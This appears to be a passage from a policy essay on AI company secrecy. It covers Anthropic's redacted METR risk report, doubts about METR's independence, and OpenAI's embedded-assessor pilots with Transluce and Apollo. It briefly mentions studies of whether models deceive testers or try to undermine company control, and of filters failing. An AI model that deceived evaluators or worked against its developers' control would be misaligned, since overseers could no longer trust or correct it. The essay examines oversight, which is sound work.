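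Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Members of Parliament don't build AI models, so the main risk of giving them the report is that they might leak it. Anthropic could let AISI read the report and brief the committee, much as Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the secret findings about encryption.

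Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. He urges Congress to subpoena the complete version. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, asks for more transparency. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgements that outsiders can't examine. Her argument applies well here because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

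Anthropic also withheld information of no obvious use to rivals. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

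### Whether METR is independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

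METR has nevertheless published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed a complete version of another report and described what Anthropic had removed from the public version. So METR can tell the public when Anthropic's reasoning is weak, but it can't force Anthropic to act.

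### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In September, Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of that promise.

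Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other private information. Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

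Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that is hard to defend on safety grounds. Some OpenAI employees fear those models most, and a criminal or a rival would learn very little from a finding that one of these models had deceived its testers. OpenAI may want to keep what it is developing secret for ordinary commercial reasons, but it could remove those details and still let Transluce publish its conclusions.

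Apollo Research has better terms for publishing. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control of them. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly too much to reach a definite answer. This became public only because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits on its work.

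### Where the two motives part

The table applies the three signs of motive to four cases.

| What the company withheld | Could it help someone do harm? | Does withholding it cost money? | Which outsiders may see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to Mythos Preview | Yes, hackers | Yes, in lost sales | AISI and the approved partners could use the model |
| GPT-4's size, data and training method | Mainly by helping rivals advance | No | OpenAI said it planned to show some advisers more |
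| Evidence removed from METR's report | Mainly by helping rivals advance | No | METR, but not British MPs |
| Results on OpenAI's internal models | Hardly | No | Transluce and a board committee |

The safety and profit reasons for secrecy overlap most for the weights of a highly capable model, so a company's decision to guard them is weak evidence of its motive. Training methods are harder to classify because there is a safety reason to hide them if the main danger is an AI race, but not if it is terrorists.

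The safety and profit motives conflict when a company finds evidence that its model deceives people or that its filters fail. The company has a commercial reason to hide that evidence, but customers and governments need it to protect themselves. Safety may justify withholding the exact words that defeat a filter until the company has fixed it, but not withholding the fact that the filter failed.

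Safety and profit also conflict when a company keeps a model's weights private but sells access to almost everyone. Keeping the weights private protects the company's income either way, but it makes the public safer only if the filters and monitoring work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no law required it to wait.
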